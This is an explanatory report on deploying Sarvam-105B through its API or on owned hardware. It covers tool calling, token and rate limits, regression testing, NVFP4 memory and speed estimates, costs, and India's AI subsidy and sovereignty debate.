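| | sarvam-105b | sarvam-105b-conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On by default, can be turned off | Always off |
| Context window | 128K tokens | 32K tokens |
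| Longest answer | 4,096 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the plan | 8,192 tokens, or the plan's limit if lower |
| Default temperature | 1.0 with reasoning, 0.6 without | 0.6 |
| Request formats | V1 and V2 | V1 only |

V1, the older request format, works only with Sarvam's models. V2 also works with the other companies' models on Token Factory. LiteLLM's guide *Sarvam.ai* gives the 8,192-token limit. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many model services.

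The main model suits work where a wrong answer is worse than a slow one, such as checking an insurance claim, comparing long contracts, writing code or making several tool calls that depend on each other. The conversational variant suits phone calls and live chat. Sarvam AI trained it further for natural, colloquial replies in Indian languages, and the company's guide for coding assistants describes it as the replacement for the retired Sarvam-30B in voice work.

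If the model generates 100 tokens per second, 500 tokens of reasoning leave a phone caller waiting in silence for five seconds. Streaming sends the reply piece by piece, but it doesn't shorten this wait because the reasoning arrives first.

The smaller window is rarely a problem in a call. With a 6,000-token prompt, 300 more tokens per exchange and 500 tokens reserved for the answer, 32,000 tokens are enough for about 85 exchanges. But a single tool result with a long policy document could use up most of the window. For chat that needs long documents and quick replies, the main model with reasoning turned off is also worth testing.

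### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a travel company's support agent receives the message "Mera Chennai wala ticket confirm hua kya? PNR 4528173906". The customer is asking whether a ticket to Chennai is confirmed, and the PNR is the ten-digit number of an Indian Railways booking. The program sends the model this message with a description of each function it offers:

```json
{
  "name": "check_pnr_status",
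  "description": "Look up a train booking. Changes nothing.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pnr": {"type": "string", "description": "Ten digits, from the ticket"}
    },
    "required": ["pnr"]
  }
}
```

Instead of a reply to the customer, the model returns a request. A field called `finish_reason` has the value `tool_calls`, and the message contains:

```json
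{
  "id": "call_71",
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "check_pnr_status",
    "arguments": "{\"pnr\": \"4528173906\"}"
  }
}
```

The model has no connection to the railway's system, so the program reads the request, runs the lookup and gets "RAC 14". RAC ("reservation against cancellation") means the passenger may board and has a seat, but gets a full berth only if someone else cancels. The program adds the model's request and this result to the conversation, both labelled `call_71`, and sends everything to the model again. The model can now tell the customer, in romanised Hindi, that the ticket allows boarding but doesn't yet include a berth.

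This can go wrong in at least four ways, even with a model that scores well on tool calling.

| Failure | In this example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The customer asks for the status and the model requests a cancellation | Require the customer's explicit confirmation before running any function that changes a booking |
| Invented argument | The customer gives no PNR and the model makes one up | Check that the number appears in the customer's messages or an earlier result, and that the booking belongs to this customer |
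| Unneeded call | The customer asks what RAC means and the model looks up a booking | Include questions that need no lookup in the tests, and cap the number of calls per message |
| Ignored result | The lookup returns RAC 14 and the model tells the customer the ticket is confirmed | Compare the status in the reply with the result, or have the program insert the status itself |

The arguments arrive as text, and Sarvam AI's *Chat Completion API* advises developers to parse and validate them before running anything. Validation catches a nine-digit PNR or a missing field, but not an invented ten-digit number. Checking the PNR against the customer's messages is therefore more useful. This check has to ignore spaces and convert Devanagari digits first, or it will block genuine requests.

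Modular, an AI software company, distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that perform actions. Tools that perform actions should have the strictest checks, because cancelling a booking by mistake can leave a customer without a seat in the holiday season. A mistaken lookup only wastes a second, as long as the program doesn't show one customer another's booking.

The `tool_choice` setting controls whether the model may call a function. The default, `auto`, leaves the choice to the model, while `none` prevents calls and `required` forces at least one. Forcing a call can cause the failures in the table, because the model must fill in the PNR field even if the customer hasn't given a PNR. On V2, the `parallel_tool_calls` setting can limit the model to one call at a time, which prevents it from requesting a cancellation and a new booking together.

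If a cancellation succeeds but the next request to the model fails, the program should retry by resending the stored result. Starting again from the customer's message could run the cancellation twice.

### Reasoning, temperature and the output limit

The default limit of 2,048 output tokens, reasoning included, applies to V1 requests that don't set `max_tokens`. Suppose a customer asks for a refund calculation that needs a 400-token answer:

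| Reasoning needed | Tokens left for the answer | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 1,448 | The full answer |
| 1,800 tokens | 248 | An answer that breaks off after 248 tokens |
| 2,500 tokens | 0 | Nothing |

In the last case the service returns an empty answer and up to 2,048 tokens of unfinished reasoning, which it bills as output. The request doesn't produce an error. The only warning is that `finish_reason` is `length` instead of `stop`, so a program should check that field on every response. The fault is hard to reproduce because the amount of reasoning varies between runs, and the same question may work on a second try.

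A limit of 4,096 tokens would fix all three cases. But that is the maximum on the pay-as-you-go plan, so a 400-token answer would still be cut off after 3,700 tokens of reasoning. Users could avoid this by moving to a higher plan, lowering the reasoning level or turning reasoning off.

The reasoning levels are low, medium and high, with low as the default. To turn reasoning off, a Python program sets `reasoning_effort` to `None`, which becomes `null` in the request. Leaving the field out keeps reasoning on, so software that strips empty fields before sending will undo the setting. The text "none" isn't a safe substitute because, according to LiteLLM, Sarvam rejects it on V1, and LiteLLM's option for dropping unsupported settings removes it and leaves reasoning on. Text in a response's `reasoning_content` field means the model is still reasoning.

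V2 has no such small default for the main model, but LiteLLM uses V1 because it found that some V2 requests to that model stall without an answer. A developer who needs V2 should set a timeout and allow retries. With a timeout of 120 seconds and two retries, a request could still take six minutes, which might be acceptable for overnight work but not for a conversation.

The default temperatures have risen since the summer, to 1.0 with reasoning and 0.6 without. Sarvam AI's *Chat Completions Overview*, written when the service still offered Sarvam-30B, lists 0.5 and 0.2. The increase can make unlikely tokens much more common, and in a tool call such a token might be a wrong digit. If the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10% at a temperature of 1.0, it picks the second one time in 10, compared with about one time in 82 at 0.5.

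The default reasoning level may have changed too, since Sarvam AI's *Chat Completion*, an older technical reference, lists it as medium. Programs should set the temperature, reasoning level and output limit explicitly. Sarvam's current defaults are a sensible starting point with reasoning on, and a lower temperature is worth trying for simple lookups with reasoning off.

### Why 128K and 160,000 can both be right

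Sarvam's service accepts 128K tokens, and the 160,000 that 葉 reports is probably what the weights can handle. Sarvam AI's model page already listed 128K before it mentioned the new weights, so the upgrade doesn't seem to have changed the service's limit.

According to LiteLLM, Sarvam's service rejects a request if the prompt plus `max_tokens` exceeds the 128K-token window, even if the actual answer would be short. A 125,000-token case file with `max_tokens` set to 8,000 totals 133,000 tokens and fails. Lowering `max_tokens` to 2,000 makes the request fit but leaves little room for reasoning. Both requests would fit in a 160,000-token window, so a company with files this long may have a reason to run the weights itself.

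### Rate limits

The service accepts 60 requests a minute for the two 105B models on the pay-as-you-go plan, 200 on Pro and 300 on Growth. The limit applies to the whole account, so extra API keys don't raise it. A question that needs one lookup takes two requests, so 60 requests cover 30 such questions.

The service returns error 429 for requests above the limit. A program should wait and try again, with a longer pause after each failure. The same applies to error 503, which means the service is overloaded. Error 402 means the account has run out of credit, and Sarvam AI notes that retrying won't help.

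### When the weights change under the same name

Developers soon notice when Sarvam retires a model name, because requests for it fail. But requests still work when Sarvam puts new weights behind an existing name, as it did in November. The new model might call a function more readily, ask for a PNR differently or write longer replies, and the developer might not find out until a customer complains.

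Sarvam's changelog has an RSS feed that announces such changes. The exact date of the switch to the new weights is unclear. An earlier copy of the model page shows the introductory prices but doesn't mention the new weights, so the switch may have come some days after the price cut. Answers logged in late November could be from either version.

The documentation gives no model ID for the original 105B weights. Both current IDs lead to the new weights, and an unknown ID returns an error. By contrast, when Sarvam AI changed its default speech-to-text model in June, it told customers how to keep the previous one by naming it in their requests.

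Anyone who needs the original must therefore run it on their own or rented hardware. Sarvam AI has published a compressed copy of it on Hugging Face as `sarvam-105b-fp8`. The Indian government's model repository, AIKosh, also has a `sarvam-105b` entry, dated 6 March but updated on 1 December, so users may want to check which weights it contains before relying on it.

A regression test shows whether a change has broken something that used to work. For the travel company, it could run as follows:

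1. Take 200 real requests from before the upgrade, with personal details removed. Include lookups, cancellations, questions that need no tool and requests that the agent should refuse.

2. Save the tool results from that time and return them whenever the model makes the same call. Live results would spoil the comparison, because a ticket that was RAC in October may be confirmed by now.

3. Use the logged answers as the baseline, or run the original weights if there are no logs. Keep the prompt and every setting the same. If the old program relied on defaults, find out what they were at the time.

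4. Have a program check the function, the arguments and the final status in each reply. Record the number of output tokens and how many answers end with `length`, since a model that reasons for longer could start to hit an old limit.

5. Count the requests that newly fail and those that newly succeed, and read every new failure.

Suppose 30 requests newly succeed and 12 newly fail, raising the score by 9 points with a margin of error of about 6. The upgrade is probably an improvement overall, but if three of the 12 failures are cancellations the customer never confirmed, the agent isn't ready for customers. It helps to decide beforehand which failures are unacceptable at any score.

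With three runs per request and two API calls per run, the whole test takes 1,200 calls, or 20 minutes at the lowest rate limit. A smaller test of 20 requests could run every day. If a change broke one request in ten, the smaller test would have about an 88% chance of showing at least one failure.

The older technical reference also describes a `system_fingerprint` field for spotting changes on Sarvam's side. Sarvam's newer example responses don't include it, but if the service still returns it, a new value is a good reason to run the full test.

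If the test finds a problem, the first thing to try is a clearer prompt or function description. A beta feature in Sarvam's Voice Agents product can then test the change on a small share of outbound calls, for instance by sending 10% to the revised agent and the rest to the original. Both would presumably still use the new weights.

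## Running the model on your own hardware

Anyone can download Sarvam-105B-1711 and run it without paying Sarvam for tokens. Control over data is usually the best reason to do so. Sarvam's service already processes requests in India, which may satisfy a rule about where data stays, but some banks and ministries don't let customer records leave their own network. 葉 reports that Sarvam is aiming the upgrade at such customers. A company that hosts the language model for a voice agent still sends callers' recordings outside its network if it uses a hosted speech service.

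Hosting the model also removes the service's rate limits and caps on answer length, and the weights change only when the organisation installs new ones. It can shorten delays slightly, since a request that stays in the building might save 20 to 50 milliseconds of network time and doesn't wait behind other companies' traffic. The financial argument for hosting depends on steady, heavy use, and is weak at Sarvam's present prices.

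In return, the organisation takes on security updates, monitoring, software upgrades and repairs. If the model runs on a single card, the service stops when that card fails. A service that has to stay up therefore needs a second machine or a hosted model to fall back on, and a bank that can't send data outside can't use the hosted model.

### How much memory the weights need

The weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics cards (GPUs) that run the model. The total size of the weights is their number, about 106 billion, multiplied by the bits used for each.

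| Format | Bits per weight | Size | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 424 GB | Rarely used for running models |
| BF16 | 16 | 212 GB | Four 80 GB cards |
| FP8 | 8 | 106 GB | Two 80 GB cards |
| NVFP4 | About 4.5 | 60 GB in theory, 65 GB as published | One 96 GB card |

The first three rows match the history of the original model. Hugging Face user abhinand converted it from 32 bits to 16 in *sarvam-105b-bf16*, so the main download was apparently twice as large as it needed to be. Sarvam AI ran the 16-bit version on four GPUs in one of its examples and used two for the 8-bit version. It offers the upgrade in two formats, but press reports describe only the NVFP4 one, so it's worth checking the other's size before downloading it.

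The published NVFP4 file is about 5 GB larger than the theoretical size because some parts stay at higher precision. *sarvam-1-NVFP4*, Sanyam0605's similar conversion of the much older Sarvam-1, leaves the output table uncompressed. If Sarvam kept both the input and output tables at 16 bits, the file would be about 62.7 GB. The rest of the difference could come from parts of the attention layers or the shared experts, which every token uses.

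The routers are also good candidates for higher precision, because a small rounding error there can send a token to a different expert. They contain only about 16 million weights, so keeping them at 32 bits, as abhinand did, adds 33 megabytes to a 16-bit model.

### How NVFP4 stores a weight

Four bits can represent only 16 values. NVFP4 uses them for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same numbers with a minus sign. Most weights are far smaller in magnitude than 0.5, so the format divides the weights into groups of 16 and gives each group its own eight-bit scale. That makes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits per group, or 4.5 bits per weight. Each table of weights also has a scale of its own, which adds almost nothing to the total size.

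Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.120. Dividing it by 6 gives a scale of 0.02. The conversion program divides every weight in the group by 0.02 and stores the nearest available value. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored value by 0.02. The table shows six of the 16 weights.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Nearest value | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.120 |
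| 0.094 | 4.7 | 4 | 0.080 |
| −0.054 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.060 |
| 0.031 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The individual errors are large, but many cancel out because each result in the network is a sum of thousands of products. Small groups also limit the damage from an unusually large weight. If the first weight were 0.600, the scale would be 0.1 and 0.031 would be rounded to 0.050, but only the other 15 weights in the group would lose accuracy.

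It is unknown how much accuracy the upgraded model loses in this format. NVIDIA describes the format as "maintaining high model accuracy" but gives no figure, and reports of the 73.9 average don't mention which format Sarvam tested. Large models usually lose little. A company can check by renting larger GPUs for a day and running the same tasks on both formats. If the results differ on 5% of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is small enough to rule out a serious loss. Measuring a one-point loss would take about 1,900 tasks. Indian-language requests are worth comparing separately, since a model may have less accuracy to spare in languages it learned from less text.

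### How many conversations fit on one card

Sarvam's NVFP4 version targets Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell workstation card, which has 96 GB of memory. The weights and the KV cache have to share that memory. With the model's compressed attention, each token takes 36,864 bytes of cache at 16 bits per value.

Vultr's launch command for the original model lets the serving software use 95% of GPU memory, which is 91.2 GB on this card. Subtracting 65 GB for the weights and, as a rough assumption, 4 GB for temporary working data leaves 22.2 GB for the cache, enough for about 602,000 tokens.

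| Conversation | Tokens | Cache at 16 bits | How many fit | How many fit with an 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chat at its end | 9,000 | 0.33 GB | 66 | 133 |
| Long contract | 32,768 | 1.21 GB | 18 | 36 |
| Full 128K window | 131,072 | 4.83 GB | 4 | 9 |
| Full 160K window | 163,840 | 6.04 GB | 3 | 7 |

The first row is the support agent from the cost example. Its conversations all start with the same 6,000-token prompt, which vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, can store just once. At 16 bits, the card then has room for about 198 of these conversations instead of 66.

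With ordinary attention, one customer-service chat would need 11.8 GB, so only one would fit.

An 8-bit cache holds twice as much as a 16-bit one, but it can reduce accuracy. The release notes for vLLM v0.18.0 list degraded accuracy with an 8-bit cache as a known problem for Qwen3.5, another company's model, on Nvidia's B200. It makes sense to start with 16 bits and switch to 8 only if the card runs out of memory and tests show that accuracy remains acceptable.

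These figures rely on the sizes published for the original model. The `config.json` file in the download shows whether they also hold for the upgrade. It should list 32 layers, and if Sarvam uses DeepSeek's field names, `kv_lora_rank` and `qk_rope_head_dim` should add up to 576, the number of values cached per token in each layer. vLLM also prints its cache capacity in tokens when it starts. A capacity near 600,000 would confirm the estimate, while one near 17,000 would mean the software is storing full keys and values, and a different version or attention setting is needed.

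### Setting up a server

1. **Choose the file.** For one 96 GB Blackwell card, only the NVFP4 version fits. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with NVFP4 numbers, while older ones have to unpack them first. That can still work. Downing (2026), in *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s*, reports that a lawyer's machine runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its experts in NVFP4, at up to 184 tokens per second on code. Twelve old cards use a lot of power, though, and setting them up takes skill.

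2. **Choose the serving software and fix its version.** Sarvam has published instructions for both vLLM and SGLang. vLLM had no built-in support for the original at first, so Sarvam supplied a script, *hotpatch vllm*, that installs vLLM 0.15.0 and adds the missing model definitions. Vultr's command uses the standard v0.18.0 package without the script, so later versions apparently support the design. Running the old script now would replace a newer vLLM with 0.15.0. Once a version works, keep it in a container, a package that holds the software and everything it depends on, so that an update can't break the server unexpectedly.

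3. **Launch the model.** Sarvam's inference recipe for the upgrade should take priority. Without it, this vLLM command, adapted from those for the original, is a reasonable start:

```bash
vllm serve ./sarvam-105b-1711-nvfp4 \
  --trust-remote-code \
  --tensor-parallel-size 1 \
  --max-model-len 131072 \
  --gpu-memory-utilization 0.95 \
  --enable-auto-tool-choice \
  --tool-call-parser glm45 \
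  --reasoning-parser glm45
```

The path is the folder with the downloaded files. The `tensor-parallel-size` setting is the number of GPUs that share the model. The `trust-remote-code` setting lets the server run Python code that comes with the weights, so a bank's security team will want to read that code first and then block the machine's internet access. Sarvam's SGLang command for the original model also selects attention software that Nvidia's engineers used on the older H100. Some of it probably won't run on an RTX Pro card, so it's better to let SGLang choose the software.

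4. **Test the parsers.** The model writes a tool call as marked-up text. The tool-call parser turns that text into the structured request that an application expects. Sarvam's SGLang command uses a parser called `glm45`, written for GLM-4.5, but its vLLM commands for the original set no parser at all. Anyone who copies those may find the raw markup in the reply, and the function never runs. Send a request that needs a lookup and check that `finish_reason` is `tool_calls`. Then send one that needs reasoning and check that the working is in its own field and not in the answer.

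5. **Run a load test.** Start with one request at a time and increase to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 at once, using real prompts. At each level, record how long 95% of requests take to produce their first token and the gap between later tokens. For Sarvam's 30B model in voice agents, Nvidia and Sarvam aimed for under 1,000 milliseconds and under 15 milliseconds respectively. Their test used an average of 3,584 input tokens and 128 output tokens. The highest level that meets the organisation's own targets is the card's practical capacity.

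The main problems reported with the earlier models are below, along with how likely each is to affect the upgrade.

| Problem | Is it likely to persist? |
|---|---|
| vLLM couldn't load the original without a patch | No, if vLLM is version 0.18.0 or later |
| The original failed to start in vLLM with version 5 of Transformers, a library that reads model settings | Probably not. vLLM's *[Transformers v5] SarvamMLAForCausalLM* (2026) describes the error, and developers have since closed the issue |
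| The 8-bit original hung and crashed in vLLM unless the user set `VLLM_USE_FLASHINFER_MOE_FP8=0` | Probably not with NVFP4, which uses different code for the experts |
| Sarvam-30B's reasoning appeared in its visible answers, as *sarvam runtime optimized* reports | Possibly, if the reasoning parser is missing or wrong |

### How fast it runs

Faisal reports that, according to Sarvam's announcement, the company has doubled the model's tokens per second on a single Nvidia GPU. Faisal doesn't specify the GPU, the number of simultaneous requests or the speeds before and after. The number format matters most, because if Sarvam compared an 8-bit original with an NVFP4 upgrade, the smaller format could account for most of the gain. The 8-bit original wouldn't fit on a 96 GB card, so that comparison would need a larger data-centre GPU.

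Nvidia measured a fourfold gain in total server output for Sarvam-30B, with each user receiving 75 tokens per second. Better software on the H100 roughly doubled output, and moving to a Blackwell B200 and NVFP4 roughly doubled it again. The fourfold figure doesn't apply to the 105B model, which is more than three times as large, on a workstation card.

Memory speed sets a rough upper limit on how fast the upgraded model can generate text. To write a token, the GPU has to read every weight that the token uses, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell reads about 1.8 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200. For a single request, the GPU reads about 10.5 GB per token: 3.5 GB of routed experts, 6.7 GB of other weights and 0.3 GB of cache. That limits the RTX Pro 6000 to about 170 tokens per second.

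When the GPU serves several requests together, it reads the shared parts once for all of them. But each request's token goes to different experts, so the GPU reads more of the experts. With 32 requests, it reads about 87% of the experts at every step, assuming each token's choice of experts is independent.

| Requests at once | Data read per step | Highest speed per request | Highest total speed |
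|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 GB | 171 tokens per second | 171 tokens per second |
| 4 | 20.8 GB | 86 | 345 |
| 8 | 32.0 GB | 56 | 449 |
| 32 | 66.3 GB | 27 | 865 |
| 64 | 83.2 GB | 22 | 1,379 |

Real speeds will be lower, perhaps by half, because the GPU also has to process new prompts and do the calculations. Speculative decoding can raise speeds: a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them together.

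*Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different model on a small Nvidia computer. One request ran at 101 tokens per second, and four simultaneous requests reached 196 in total, or 49 each. With a 32K-token prompt, the first token took 9.7 seconds to appear, so long documents are worth testing separately.

This card could handle at most about six simultaneous requests while meeting Nvidia's 15-millisecond target for the gap between tokens. A slower rate is usually enough for a voice agent, because people speak only two or three words a second, or about four tokens a second in Hindi. At 27 tokens per second, the first 15-token phrase is ready for the text-to-speech system about half a second after the first token.

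### When owning a card pays for itself

The break-even volume is the number of tasks a month at which Sarvam's bill would equal the cost of owning the hardware. The calculation below uses the support agent and claims program from the cost examples, with these assumptions:

- A workstation with one RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell costs ₹1,500,000 and lasts three years, which comes to ₹41,667 a month.
- Electricity and cooling cost ₹6,000 a month.
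- An engineer who costs ₹200,000 a month spends a fifth of the time on the server, or ₹40,000.
- The card generates 400 tokens per second in total, just under half the theoretical limit for 32 requests.
- The support agent runs at full load for ten hours a day, 30 days a month, and the claims program runs around the clock.
- The company pays no interest, buys no spare machine and can reclaim GST. Sarvam's plan fees are left out.

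The total is ₹87,667 a month, or ₹47,667 without the engineer. Dividing it by Sarvam's charge per task gives the break-even volume:

| Task and Sarvam's rates | Sarvam's charge per task | Break-even without staff costs | Break-even with staff costs | One card's monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support conversation, present rates | ₹0.063 | 752,000 | 1,383,000 | 432,000 |
| Support conversation, 24 November rates | ₹0.458 | 104,000 | 192,000 | 432,000 |
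| Insurance claim, present rates | ₹0.29 | 164,000 | 302,000 | 105,000 |
| Insurance claim, 24 November rates | ₹0.66 | 72,000 | 133,000 | 105,000 |

At current rates, the card can't handle enough work to pay for itself on either task, even if the engineer's time is free. Running at full capacity, it would replace only about ₹27,000 worth of support conversations a month. Sarvam can charge so little partly because it has many customers and can process more requests together on faster GPUs. It may also be pricing below cost during the introductory period.

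If Sarvam returns to the rates of 24 November, the company with the support agent would instead break even at 192,000 conversations a month, less than half of the card's capacity. Most of the difference comes from the higher price of cached input. The company pays nothing extra to reuse a stored prompt on its own card.

The speed assumption affects capacity but not the break-even volume. If the load test shows 800 tokens per second, one card could handle 864,000 support conversations. At present rates, that volume would cover the cost of the hardware and electricity, but not the cost of the engineer. A company with enough volume to consider buying a card should first rent a similar one for a few days to run the load test, then wait for Sarvam's 2027 prices.

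## How far the model is independent of foreign technology

A company that runs Sarvam-105B-1711 on its own server doesn't need Sarvam's service, but it still needs an American graphics card. Whether the model counts as "sovereign AI" depends on what the term covers, so it is clearer to ask about each kind of dependence separately. Sarvam AI's website describes its platform as "developed and operated entirely in India", which covers the people and the place but not the chips, the underlying software or the funding.

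| Question | Answer for Sarvam-105B-1711 | Foreign part |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the weights? | Sarvam, from scratch | Published methods, several of them Chinese |
| On what data? | Web text, code, open datasets and synthetic text that Sarvam selected | Some of the sources |
| On whose chips? | Nvidia H100s in India for the original, unclear for the upgrade | The chips |
| With what software? | Sarvam's own code and Nvidia's libraries | Much of the foundation |
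| Where does it run? | In India on Sarvam's service, or wherever a user installs it | The chips again |
| Who owns the company? | Its founders and investors, perhaps soon including the Indian government | American venture capital funds |
| Who could withdraw access? | Sarvam can close its service but can't recall downloaded weights | Supply of new chips |

India can keep using this model whatever happens abroad, but it can't yet make the equipment needed to train or run one.

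### Who made the weights, and from what

Sarvam chose the 105B's layers, pre-training text and tokeniser itself. For Sarvam-M, its 2025 model, Mistral had already made those choices, because Sarvam further trained the French company's Mistral Small, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as Sarvam-M's architecture. Mistral's tokeniser had no tokens for Odia. Sarvam could teach the model new skills, but it couldn't change Mistral's choices without starting again.

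Sarvam-M was at little risk of a legal cut-off, because it came under the same Apache 2.0 licence as the 105B and nobody could recall copies of it. But if Mistral had stopped publishing weights, Sarvam would have had nothing newer to build the next version on, a problem that a company able to pre-train its own models doesn't have.

Outsiders can partly check the claim that Sarvam trained the 105B from scratch by comparing its weights with those of other open models. Weights that start as a copy of another model usually stay measurably close to it. Sarvam borrowed some methods from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek's form of attention and MiniMax's training objective, but these are published, and their inventors can't stop Sarvam from using methods it already knows.

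The training data is harder to call Indian. Sarvam's March post lists general web text and prompts from open datasets, although its website mentions "sovereign data". NVIDIA also lists its own Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. Sarvam's post doesn't name the models that generated the synthetic pre-training text, so some of those may be foreign too. The data's origin matters more for quality than for control, because Sarvam keeps its copy even if the original source disappears.

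### The dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia would be the hardest supplier to replace. Besides the H100 chips, it contributed software for pre-training, alignment and serving, according to Sarvam AI's March post. Sarvam used Nvidia's ModelOpt to make the 8-bit version of the original model, according to Sarvam AI's model card. The smallest version of the upgrade uses Nvidia's NVFP4 format.

Training on thousands of chips deepens the dependence. Each GPU works on part of the data, and all of them must combine their results before the next step. If the connections between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Nvidia reports that generic training software couldn't keep up with Sarvam's workload. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion, but the problem is real, and Sarvam would have to solve it again if it moved to another maker's chips.

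A new chip supplier wouldn't necessarily be from a different country either. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) names five American companies as sources of the chips in India's public computing programme: Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google. An opinion piece in Rising Kashmir argues that the programme also builds habits that will outlast the hardware, because a generation of Indian engineers will have worked only with a foreign company's instruction set.

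The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and could in principle limit sales to India. Chips already in India would keep working, and the upgraded model needs only one card to run, so a cut-off would do little immediate harm to its users. They would feel the effects later, as cards failed and demand grew. A cut-off would do much more harm to Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model, which will need thousands of chips for training.

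The weights aren't tied to Nvidia. A developer can convert them to another number format and run them on other chips if the serving software supports the model's design. Anyone worried about supply could try this now, while replacement cards are still easy to buy.

### What the public paid for

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main AI programme. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.1 billion (a crore is ten million). By 9 February 2026 the programme had received ₹401 crore in cash, less than 4% of its budget, according to the personal site veda.ng, which cites parliamentary records.

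The Mission mostly subsidises access to chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies offer GPUs at an hourly price, the government approves the companies and their users, and the Mission pays part of that price. Press Information Bureau (2025) lists Yotta Data Services, which supplied Sarvam, among seven bidders in a round that brought the total on offer to 34,333 GPUs.

Sarvam received 4,096 Nvidia H100s, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards the total cost of ₹246.71 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* attributes the same figures to IndiaAI's website and gives the period as six months. The subsidy is 40% of the total, or about $10.7 million out of $26.6 million.

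The ₹246.71 crore is probably the full rental bill, which would leave ₹148.03 crore for Sarvam to pay. Six months on 4,096 GPUs is about 17.9 million GPU-hours, so the total works out at ₹137.50 an hour. That is close to the Mission's lowest tender price for an H100, which was ₹134.10 an hour on a one-month contract, according to veda.ng.

Other sources suggest that the government covered more. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore, which is the full cost. The headline of the Outlook Business report also mentions a 100% subsidy for companies building foundational models.

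The difference may lie in what the government gets in return. In Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, Kumar describes the arrangement as computing power in exchange for equity. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government could get 1–2% of the company through convertible instruments, which later turn into shares. At Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, the 40% subsidy would be worth about 0.7% of the company and the whole bill about 1.8%. A stake of 1–2% fits the whole bill better, although a 30% discount on the share price would bring the subsidy's share up to 1%. Without seeing the contracts, it's safest to treat ₹98.68 crore as the reported subsidy and ₹246.71 crore as the most the government is likely to have paid for this allocation.

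Kumar also points out that the subsidy went to the cloud providers, not to Sarvam, as Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports. So Sarvam didn't receive cash it could spend on something else, but it still benefited because it got the chips for less.

### Whether the upgrade used subsidised chips

It isn't clear whose chips Sarvam used to train the upgrade. The six-month allocation had probably ended long before. Even if it began as late as September 2025, it would have run out in March 2026, eight months before the release.

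Sarvam may have received another allocation. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint, which counts 16 subsidy approvals for nine model builders up to 8 October, so at least one builder received more than one.

If the upgrade consisted mainly of new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Sarvam could have paid for it without public help. Half a million H100-hours, for example, would cost about ₹6.7 crore (roughly $720,000) at the tender price, and the company had raised $234 million a few months earlier. Private funding is therefore more likely, but Sarvam could settle the question by naming the provider and the dates.

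In either case, the upgrade benefits from the earlier subsidy. If it builds on the original's pre-training, as seems likely, it reuses the most expensive part of the work that the public helped fund. This is a proper use of the subsidy, because a government that wants a lasting Indian model would want the original to be improved.

### Why Token Factory caused a dispute

Token Factory lets a business use several models through one API and sends each request to a suitable group of GPUs in India, as Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) describes.

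*Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models in the launch catalogue were Chinese, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The other two were Google's Gemma and Sarvam's own 105B.

On 17 November, the day after the launch, co-founder Vivek Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) quotes him as saying that India is "exporting data and importing intelligence". Token Factory helps with the first problem by keeping data in India, but customers who choose DeepSeek still rely on a foreign model.

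Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security and digital policy researcher, argue that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was supposed to develop, and they question how the government distributed that support. According to ThePrint's analysis, foundation-model builders received 83% of the ₹1,275 crore in committed computing subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. It's fair to ask why one of these companies is promoting Chinese models if the government favours a few companies to get Indian ones.

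Bordoloi objects more bluntly that public money is in effect subsidising GPUs that mostly run Chinese models. There is little evidence that subsidised chips run Token Factory, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on that. A subsidy for training leaves a company with more of its own money for other projects, and being chosen by the government probably helped Sarvam attract investors. Customers that build their prompts and tests around DeepSeek also have less reason to switch to an Indian model later.

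The claim that Sarvam's share left too little for researchers is weaker. According to press figures collected by veda.ng, cloud companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the Mission, but the government had assigned only 12,638 of them to users. Slow approvals or strict eligibility rules may have held researchers back more than a shortage of chips did. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan themselves mostly blame government policy, which they say supports selected champions without creating the conditions for a whole industry.

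### How well Sarvam's reply holds up

Kumar replied that Token Factory runs on privately bought GPUs, that Indian companies want open models hosted in India with low latency, and that Sarvam is still training its own models.

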